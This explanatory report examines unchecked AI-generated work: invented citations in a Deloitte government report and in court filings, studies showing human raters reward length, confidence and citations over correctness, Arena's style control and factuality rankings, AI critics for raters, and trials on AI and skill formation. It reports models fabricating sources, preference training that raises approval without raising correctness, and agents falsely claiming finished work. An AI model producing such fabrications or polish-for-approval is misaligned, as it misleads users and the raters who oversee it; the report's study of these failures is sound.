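In 149 answers (15.0%), respondents described looking for signs that a person had paid attention to a document. About half of this group (76) treated stock formatting and phrasing, such as long dashes, as a sign that nobody had reviewed the work. Polish could also mislead respondents. One described drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics".

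These percentages don't measure how often colleagues send unchecked work. The question invited complaints, and people who didn't mention extra checking may still do a lot of it. Everyone surveyed worked for one technology company, and only about one in thirteen of the people invited gave a usable response. The survey also can't show whether recipients guess correctly about which documents were checked, since a colleague may have checked every figure and left the AI's formatting alone.

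### The workslop survey

A year earlier, in August and September 2025, BetterUp and a Stanford University laboratory surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers. The survey popularised the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that lacks the substance to move a task forward but "masquerades as good work", a phrase quoted in 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable*. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took an average of two hours to resolve. BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

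Those two cost figures are inconsistent as stated. At $186 a month for each of 10,000 employees, the total would be about $22 million a year. The $9 million is correct if the $186 applies only to the 40% who received workslop.

Most of the cost may not be due to AI either. AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* reports that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than recipients would have needed if the sender hadn't used AI. If the $186 covers the full two hours, AI accounts for about a sixth of it, or $31.

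BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the problem. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) describes it as a leadership coaching platform, and BetterUp's infographic about the survey ends by advertising its own product as the solution. The time estimates come from recipients' memories, and recipients couldn't know whether a sender had spent an hour on the slides' appearance or a minute on the whole presentation.

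### When reviewing takes longer than creating

*Like drinking from a firehose*, by Tate and Yang, information management researchers at Victoria University of Wellington, describes how AI has shifted work from people who create a report to people who review it. The paper draws on a panel discussion and conversations with organisations. Creators used to do about 80% of the work on an advanced draft, and reviewers did the other 20% by polishing it. Now creators do less than 20% and reviewers more than 80%. A creator who knows little about the subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting and rewriting it.

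Reviewers' share of the total time would rise even if they spent no longer on each report, because creators now spend much less. Reviewers' workload grows only if each report needs more correction or creators send more reports, as happened with pull requests at the software company that doubled its developers' output.

In this account, reviewers who used to polish drafts now spend their time removing invented facts, which partly contradicts the idea that people now polish instead of checking. But Tate and Yang also report that reviewers sometimes "let it go" when they can't keep up, and then nobody checks the draft. Tate and Yang didn't measure anyone's time, so their percentages are best treated as impressions.

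### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte's contract was worth A$439,000 (about US$290,000). The review cited academic papers that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, as Fortune (2025) reports. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and alerted the press.

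The false references looked as complete as real ones. In correspondence later released by the department (DEWR), a journalist asks about a book that the report attributes to Lisa Burton Crawford. The reference gives a full title, a publisher, a year and the page range 47–9. The precise page range and the quotation marks around a judge's supposed words both suggest that the writer had the source open. Someone has to look for the book or read the judgment to find the problem. Rudge knew the field and, according to BusinessNow.mt's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian Government*, cross-checked the citations.

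The department replaced the report in October. According to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the new version had a rewritten reference list and removed more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes. Deloitte also disclosed in the new version that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, which it hadn't mentioned in the original. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of the contract, as reported in Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. The department posted further corrections in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

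In *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*, Rudge objects that the corrections replaced fake references with "five, six or seven or eight" new ones. If a claim had come from a particular source, the obvious correction would have been to cite that source. A cluster of new references suggests that someone looked for support after the claim was written, although several sources can support a true claim.

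In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This is direct evidence that verification was missing, but it doesn't show that the team was working on presentation instead, since the AI could also have formatted the false footnotes. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes similar errors in a report from one of Deloitte's main competitors.

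### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and AI models sometimes invent these. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented or otherwise false AI material. By late November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In October, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer.

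A recent English case shows how an invented citation can look real. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor recorded her decision to continue prosecuting a boy for something he had allegedly done at 11. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), she cited "*R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529" three times in that record. The citation has the standard format for a criminal decision of the Court of Appeal, with the year, court and case number, and English courts often use an initial to protect someone's identity.

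The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The error came to light only in October, when the prosecution service disclosed the record and the boy's lawyers found that the cited case didn't exist. The false citation reportedly came from an AI answer to an internet search. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory but decided that the error didn't affect the outcome (see also Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*).

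Other inventions are attributed to real people. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge who warned that invented opinions can harm the reputations of the judges falsely named as having written them. She also said that such errors waste the time and money of the court and the opposing side.

Courts sometimes order whoever filed a flawed document to pay the people who checked it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026, a federal judge ordered a New York lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false citations in the lawyer's filings. The judge had already ended the case as a sanction.

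In a Delaware case, the court itself found the false citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers. A third lawyer had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that he had also broken the rules of professional conduct but didn't fine him.

Two other cases come closer to showing effort spent on a filing's appearance. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false legal claims in place. In an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, someone deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up. Such edits can make a filing harder to check, because an opponent can quickly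 show that a case doesn't exist but needs to know or research the law to refute an unsupported statement. Still, two cases can't show how common this is, and whoever made these edits may have been trying to hide errors rather than misjudging what needed work.

### Why the number of cases is not a failure rate

The database lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI tools for the decline and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem.

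He may be right, but the latest figures are probably incomplete. The database had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 cases from November's total leaves 944 for earlier years, so the count for those years has since grown by about a third. A 23% increase from late additions would bring the third-quarter figure up to the current first-quarter figure.

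Charlotin says that the database doesn't track all fake citations. Even a complete count wouldn't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. If people wrote a million filings with AI and courts dealt with half of the faulty ones, the failure rate would be about 0.5%. If they wrote 200,000 and courts dealt with a tenth of the faulty ones, it would be about 12%.

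Tests of legal research tools don't provide the missing rate either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools that retrieve documents before answering. Those rates measure errors in the tools' answers, some of which a careful lawyer would remove before filing.

The errors people catch are probably also easier to find than the rest. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. A search can reveal a fake case in a minute, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument.

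### When polish stops being a sign of care

Recipients who can't check everything have to decide which documents need a closer look, and polish used to help them. Suppose half of all reports are written carefully. If 90% of careful reports and 30% of careless ones look polished, a polished report has a 75% chance of being careful. If AI makes 95% of both kinds look polished, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for a report picked at random.

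Research on scientific papers suggests that elaborate writing has become a less reliable sign of quality. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers shared publicly, often before peer review. They used word patterns in the abstracts to identify probable AI use. For preprints from 2023 onwards, they examined whether the complexity of the writing was related to publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

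More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. Similarly, in the consultants' experiment, better writing became a sign of a wrong answer once some of the writers had AI.

Complexity isn't the same as polish, however. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word:

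Flesch score = 206.8 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 60. With 25 words and 1.8 syllables, it scores about 29 and so counts as much more complex. Replacing "use" with "utilise" throughout a paper would make it more complex by this measure without improving its polish or its science.

The study also compared different papers from the same period, rather than the same authors' papers before and after they began using AI. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their method almost certainly misses authors who edit AI text heavily, so the papers it classified as AI-assisted may come disproportionately from authors who edited little and may also have been less careful with their research. Reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding like AI.

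AI style is now too common to identify a careless minority. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) documents how common it is in one field. The Microsoft employees who look for long dashes and stock phrases are trying to replace the lost signal, but a sender can remove these in a minute without checking any facts. Some respondents even thought good AI use should leave no trace.

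If colleagues judge care by such traces, senders have a new reason to polish a document's presentation. In 48 answers to Choudhuri and colleagues, respondents instead wanted senders to say what they had checked. A sender could lie about that too, but the recipient could see from an honest list which claims still need checking.

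## Human raters whose judgments train AI models

When people who compare answers for an AI developer prefer a polished but wrong one, their choice helps train the next model, and everyone who uses that model may get more answers like it. Experiments with paid raters and votes on public ranking sites show that people reward length, a confident tone and the mere presence of citations, sometimes more than correctness. It is harder to tell how much these preferences affect the models.

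### From a choice to a trained model

Preference training means training a model on human judgments of which of its answers is better. The usual version has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person reads both and picks the better one.
3. Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them. This is a second model that gives any answer a score, and the fitting adjusts the scores until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
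4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The third step usually relies on a simple formula for the chance that people choose answer A over answer B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A reward model scores answers to predict which one a human rater would prefer. In the usual design, equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by public vote, wrote in 2024 that developers optimise most language models using a reward model or an AI judge that approximates human preference. Developers also train models on tasks that software can check, such as code with tests, so human choices matter most for work that has no automatic check, such as reports and advice.

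The data record which answer a rater picked but not why. Suppose raters notice 30% of factual errors, and whenever they notice one, they choose the other answer. When they notice none, they choose the more polished answer 80% of the time, or pick at random if the two look equally polished.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Polished against plain, both right | Polished wins 80% |
| Right against wrong, equally polished | Right wins 65% |
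| Polished but wrong against plain but right | Polished but wrong wins 56% |

The reward model has to score the polished wrong answer about 0.24 points above the plain right one to match the last row. Polish also gains an answer more votes than correctness does. An answer that is both polished and right still does best, so training also favours correctness, but only weakly where raters miss most errors and not at all where they can't see them. Training on approval from raters who make mistakes can raise approval without raising correctness.

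### What paid raters reward

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers look for ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI. Other crowdworkers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered it much less.

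Part of that difference may come from the method, because a regression gives too little weight to anything people record unreliably. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about anything else (0.64 on a scale where 1 is full agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals). Still, raters can't mark an answer down for an error they haven't noticed.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write in an assertive or a cautious tone, then checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall and missed more of them in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers reported more.

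The researchers also found early signs that training passes this bias on to models. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model, which differed from the others in many ways besides its preference training.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how raters weigh factual errors against length and grammar. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, some correct and some with deliberate errors, and edited by hand those that didn't follow instructions. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The researchers recruited 377 crowdworkers to compare the answers in pairs, and 20 "experts", people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country,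 to judge a sample of 200 pairs. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical errors only, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

These ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one about 58% of the time among crowdworkers but only 31% among experts, counting ties as half a win. Crowdworkers did not ignore errors completely, since they would prefer the correct answer 59% of the time when both were long. But halving a correct answer's length lowered its rating from crowdworkers by 121 points, while three major errors lowered a long answer's rating by only 66.

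A 100-word answer can contain twice as much advice as a 50-word one, so length isn't purely a matter of presentation. Raters can reasonably prefer a longer answer if the extra advice is sound, but that preference is much harder to defend if the advice is unsound, such as drinking ten cups of coffee.

The experts took about two minutes per pair, enough to read both answers and perhaps look up one or two facts. Their ratings are imprecise because each version had only about 33 comparisons, and their degrees did not make them experts on the questions. Both studies used models from 2023 and raters from crowdworking sites. Developers can train their raters, give them more time and hire specialists, so we can't assume the raters used for today's models miss errors at the same rate.

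Even when people aren't comparing two answers, they trust longer ones more. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. This resembles the fluency effect, with length as the cue instead of ease of reading. Changing the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence reduced the problem and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, Hosking's results suggest that raters may penalize a model for admitting doubt.

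### Citations that people don't need to open

Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions and might not care enough to check them. People who vote on public ranking sites usually judge answers to their own questions. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes in spring 2025 from users who typed in a question and chose between answers from two unnamed AI models. Nearly all the models could search the web and cite what they found.

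Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used an AI system to compare each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. The number of irrelevant citations predicted votes almost as strongly as the number of supporting ones, with weights of 0.27 and 0.29. In either case, one step up on the study's standardised scale would raise an answer's chance of beating an otherwise evenly matched answer from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

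A citation is useful because it makes a claim easier to check, but a reader who doesn't open the link can't tell a relevant source from an irrelevant one. For that reader, the citation is an untested sign of care, like the page range in Deloitte's invented references.

Miroyan and colleagues describe their results as correlations, which don't prove that irrelevant citations won votes. Answers with many citations may also have contained more useful claims. Users' preference for longer answers was weaker for simple factual questions (a weight of 0.156) than for questions overall (0.334). Three experts reviewed 100 of the votes and, leaving out ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time. Random choices would have agreed 50% of the time, so the votes partly reflect quality but also contain a lot of noise or personal taste.

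### Separating style from strength in a ranking

Developers watch public rankings closely, so a bias in the votes can influence models even if nobody trains on the votes directly. The research group LMSYS, which started Arena's site under the name Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction called style control in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) extends the formula above by adding style to the difference between the two models:

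P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

d = (strength of A − strength of B) + the sum of (weight × style difference) over all style features

The features are the answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words) and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. For each feature, the style difference is (A − B) / (A + B), where A and B are the two answers' values. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then puts the differences on a common scale.

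A regression estimates the strengths and the weights together from the votes. It can separate the two because the same model writes long answers to some questions and short answers to others.

This made-up comparison uses the weights LMSYS published. The rescaling uses assumed typical spreads of 0.25 for length and 0.5 for the other features.

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | (A − B) / (A + B) | Rescaled | Weight | Effect on d |
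|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 600 | 300 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.249 | 0.332 |
| Lists | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Headings | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| Bold passages | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Total | | | | | | 0.430 |

If the two models were equally strong, A would win 61% of the time on style alone. If B were stronger by 0.3, it would win 57% of the time with the same style as A, but only 47% against A's longer and more heavily formatted answer. If all their comparisons looked like this one, a ranking based on the raw votes would put A first, and a ranking with style control would put B first.

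Length matters most in this example, as it did in the real votes. The weights for formatting are small partly because long answers tend to contain more lists and headings, so the weight for length captures most of their shared effect. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

Several models changed places when LMSYS applied the correction, although the top model stayed first.

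| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

(LMSYS also writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its overall table that model stays sixth.)

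Style control can overcorrect. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which may make an answer both longer and better. The regression would then attribute some of the real improvement to length. Style control can also undercorrect, because it adjusts only for the features someone thought to measure. In 2025, Arena added emoji and tone to the features it measured, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for these features lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4. The site's operators had already complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

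Companies can target votes on Chatbot Arena by customising a model for the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that companies also tested models there privately and published only selected scores. It argues that some companies had much more access to the site's data than others, and that this made it easier for them to fit models to its voters.

Arena now publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The style-controlled version was the default view for text in late October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. For search, Arena made the version without style control the default in August 2025 because style seemed to affect votes differently than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026, Arena also began correcting some votes for a preference for the answer on the left. Scale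 AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, also uses style control in its public ranking, according to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

### Whether good formatting deserves its reward

Style control may seem to unfairly penalize a model for writing well. Numbered steps help someone follow a recipe, bold type helps a patient find the dose, and a longer answer may include an exception that a short one leaves out. Arena accepts that rewarding style isn't wrong, since communicating well is part of a chatbot's job.

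That is a good reason to give layout some weight, though it doesn't settle how much. A clear list shouldn't make up for dangerous advice within it. Counting headings doesn't show whether they help anyone, so neither the raw ranking nor the corrected one distinguishes useful formatting from decoration. Irrelevant citations can't be defended this way, because they waste the time of any reader who opens one.

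In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines human votes with a direct measure of errors, instead of treating style as a warning sign. AI search agents identify the claims in each answer that can be checked on the web and estimate how likely each one is to be true. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison. These comparisons get 25% of the weight, and human votes get the rest. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that giving factuality 100% of the weight would favour answers that say almost nothing, because the easiest way to avoid false claims is to make none.

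The agents have assessed more than 2 million claims. Text answers averaged 5 claims, of which 87% were true, and search answers averaged nearly 10, of which 89% were true. There were therefore about two false claims for every three text answers and one for every search answer. To cast a single unpaid vote between two search answers, a careful voter would have to check almost 20 claims, which would take about 20 minutes at a minute each.

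Votes and factuality were only weakly related. Models from nearly all companies have become more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's have also become steadily more factual. The factuality of Google's and Anthropic's models stayed about the same over the past year. This pattern would fit training that raised approval without raising correctness at several companies, but it doesn't prove that this happened. A model can also win votes by following instructions better or answering harder questions, and a model that attempts more obscure claims may become more useful while the share of its claims that are true stays the same. The AI agents that check the claims can also make mistakes, and Arena describes their checking as very pedantic.

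### Help for raters

Raters can be asked for separate scores, so that good prose can't hide a low score for accuracy. Wu and Aji tried this with scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language. It made GPT-4 a much better judge of facts, but didn't significantly improve the crowdworkers' judgments. A separate accuracy score doesn't help a rater who hasn't found the error. The graders in the consultants' experiment had a similar problem, because they could score a note's coherence without knowing which recommendation was right.

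Another approach is to give raters a list of possible faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained AI models at OpenAI to write critiques of AI-written code. For code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The AI critics also caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. They found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many "flawless" answers the critics examined.

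The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones.

Marking a sound answer as faulty teaches the model something wrong, just as missing a bug does. Suppose 20 out of 100 programs have a serious bug. A rater working alone finds 8 and flags no sound programs, which leaves 12 wrong labels. With a critic, the rater finds 16 bugs, but the critic also reports invented bugs in 12 of the 80 sound programs. If the rater believes every report, 16 labels are wrong (4 missed bugs and 12 false alarms), so the training data are worse even though the rater has found twice as many bugs. If the rater checks each report and rejects 9 of the 12 false ones, only 7 wrong labels remain.

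With a critic, the rater therefore checks reported faults instead of searching for them. That is usually easier, since a report can name the line and an input that makes it fail. But a rater who accepts a critique because it sounds expert still has the original problem, now with the critique. The 63% figure also measures human preference between two pieces of writing, and McAleese and colleagues used preference training to make the critics, so the count of bugs is better evidence that the critics help. These results are more than two years old, and both the critics and the code they would have to check have improved greatly since then.

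Developers could also replace human raters with AI judges, but these have their own biases. GPT-4 penalised factual errors more heavily than crowdworkers did, but it still rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones (1206 to 1096). *Style Outweighs Substance* examined newer AI judges and found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave.

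In July 2026, Arena introduced an automatic evaluation that uses reward models trained on millions of its users' public votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. It can rank a new model within hours instead of days. If those users rewarded irrelevant citations, a reward model that predicts their votes accurately will reward those citations too, unless Arena corrects for it. In October, Arena launched a measure that doesn't depend on which answer people like. It checks sessions in which AI agents carry out real tasks for unauthorised actions, false attributions and claims to have finished work that the agent hasn't done.

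## Keeping people able to check AI work

Software can point raters to possible faults, but a person still has to decide whether each one is real. That takes skill, time and a reason to make the effort. In one randomised trial, programmers who learned a new tool with AI scored worse afterwards, especially on debugging, though those who used the AI to understand the code did about as well as people without it. In experiments that tried to redirect people's effort, participants planned or wrote for longer, but there was little sign that they caught more errors.

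### Learning a programming library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. The trial came out of a research fellowship programme at Anthropic. Each participant had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could ask a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested debugging, reading code and understanding the library's concepts, all of which people need to supervise AI-written code.

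In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), people with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and people without it averaged 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter in relative terms, though Anthropic calls it "17% lower". The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, which gave them practice at debugging. This is plausible, but the researchers hadn't planned to compare skills, and a few questions per skill can't measure such differences precisely.

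How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
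| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the group that had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. The people who kept asking the AI to fix or confirm their code had the lowest scores and were the slowest, though to a manager they might have looked like they were checking diligently.

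These groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working. Someone who already half understands a problem can ask a good question about concepts, while someone who is lost may have little choice but to paste in the error message. The table therefore doesn't show that telling the last four people to ask about concepts would have raised their scores to 65%.

The trial also measured how well people learned Trio, which none of them knew beforehand, so it can't show whether experienced programmers forget what they know when they use AI for years. (Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.) Participants took the quiz minutes after the tasks, and the gap could grow or shrink over the following months. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with coding agents, because people who use them spend less time working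 out what to ask.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. They had to change recruitment platforms and record screens to get a group that worked unaided. An employer who wants staff to practise without AI may have similar trouble.

### When AI helps people learn

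Other trials have found that AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students who had studied a topic with AI did better on a test taken without it than students who had studied without AI. The gain was about a quarter of what a study session without AI taught, and part of it remained a week later. Some students broke the test's rules, more of them in the AI group. When the analysis left them out, the gain shrank but did not disappear.

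The two trials gave people different reasons to work. The students' task was to learn, and they used some of the time they saved to read. The programmers knew that a quiz was coming but were told to finish as fast as possible, as they might be at work.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several such trials and finds a similar division within them. Students who had the AI explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI improved people's immediate performance but worsened their later work without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. People chose how to use the AI in all these comparisons, so stronger students may simply have asked better questions.

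Good work with AI is also a poor guide to what someone can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. In the third phase, people who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People systematically did worse without AI afterwards than their performance with it suggested. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, which would explain some of the gap. But whatever the cause, a manager who picks reviewers by how good their AI-assisted work is could overestimate how well they work alone.

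### Making people write before the AI does

Some researchers have tried adding "productive friction", meaning small obstacles that make people think before they get the AI's answer. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a version called Engage-to-Unlock with 398 people. Participants wrote an essay of at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. In the Engage-to-Unlock group, the chatbot only gave guidance until the person's draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. After that, it could write text on request.

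Another group had an ordinary chatbot from the start, and a third had no AI. In a fourth group, the chatbot switched over at times copied from people in the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless of what the writer had done by then. This group was meant to separate the effect of contributing from the effect of waiting.

Everyone then judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources. They could consult the sources but could not use AI. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support. The last column of the table is calculated from the published results.

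| Group | Writing (minutes) | Judging passages (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Flawed passages noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 | 21.0 | 43.6 | 45% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 23.3 | 22.2 | 45.5 | 49% |
| Engage-to-Unlock | 28.0 | 17.4 | 45.4 | 49% |
| Unlocked by timer | 27.6 | 20.3 | 47.9 | 53% |

With Engage-to-Unlock, people spent almost five minutes more writing and almost five minutes less checking than with the ordinary chatbot, so the total time didn't change. Text copied from the chatbot made up 27% of their essays, compared with 47% with the ordinary chatbot. They also rated the writing as more effort, at 5.2 out of 7 compared with 4.5.

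They didn't notice significantly more flaws. When they did notice one, they more often identified correctly whether the problem lay in the evidence or the reasoning (90% compared with 78%). But the share of all flawed passages that people both noticed and classified correctly didn't differ significantly between the groups.

Su and colleagues call this more efficient evaluation, because people reached the same accuracy in less time. They suggest that writing first helped people understand the topic, which made checking quicker. That fits the idea that writers check facts as they draft. But if writing alone made checking faster, the people without AI should have been fast too, since they wrote their whole essays themselves. They took 21 minutes to judge the passages and noticed no more flaws than anyone else.

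The Engage-to-Unlock group may also have been more rushed after a longer first task. The timer group wrote for as long but spent almost three minutes longer on the passages, which counts against this explanation. But the comparison is weak, because Su and colleagues recruited the timer group separately, and 34 of its 94 members did not get the full chatbot before submitting their essays, 14 of them because of a software fault.

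People in every group missed about half of the flawed passages, even though they had the sources open and no enforced time limit. Saving five minutes of checking is a doubtful benefit when so many errors remain.

### Asking for goals before the draft

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* reports a trial in which 297 people each wrote two business briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half of them had to get through two panels before the AI wrote anything. In one, they had to state the message, the reader and the purpose. The other showed them ways to break down the task and a list of points to consider. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

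People who used the panels spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 minutes for the others. The panel users also reported a higher mental load, felt less in control and found the AI less helpful.

Their briefs scored higher, by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4 according to an AI judge and by 0.44 according to human raters, who scored a fifth of the briefs. On the second brief, the people who had used the panels earlier took no longer than the others and did slightly better. They also gave the AI clearer goals.

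In a first attempt at scoring, the AI judge's scores were sensitive to layout, and the briefs written with the panels had more headings, so the researchers removed all formatting before the final scoring. The human raters saw the formatted briefs, so part of the larger improvement they reported may come from appearance. But they reported the biggest improvement in feasibility, which is a matter of substance.

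Three days later, 65% of the people who had used the panels could say what their first brief was about, compared with 46% of the others. Only about half of the participants answered this follow-up. Even so, many people couldn't name the topic of a document they had submitted three days before, and they would struggle to answer questions about it or correct it.

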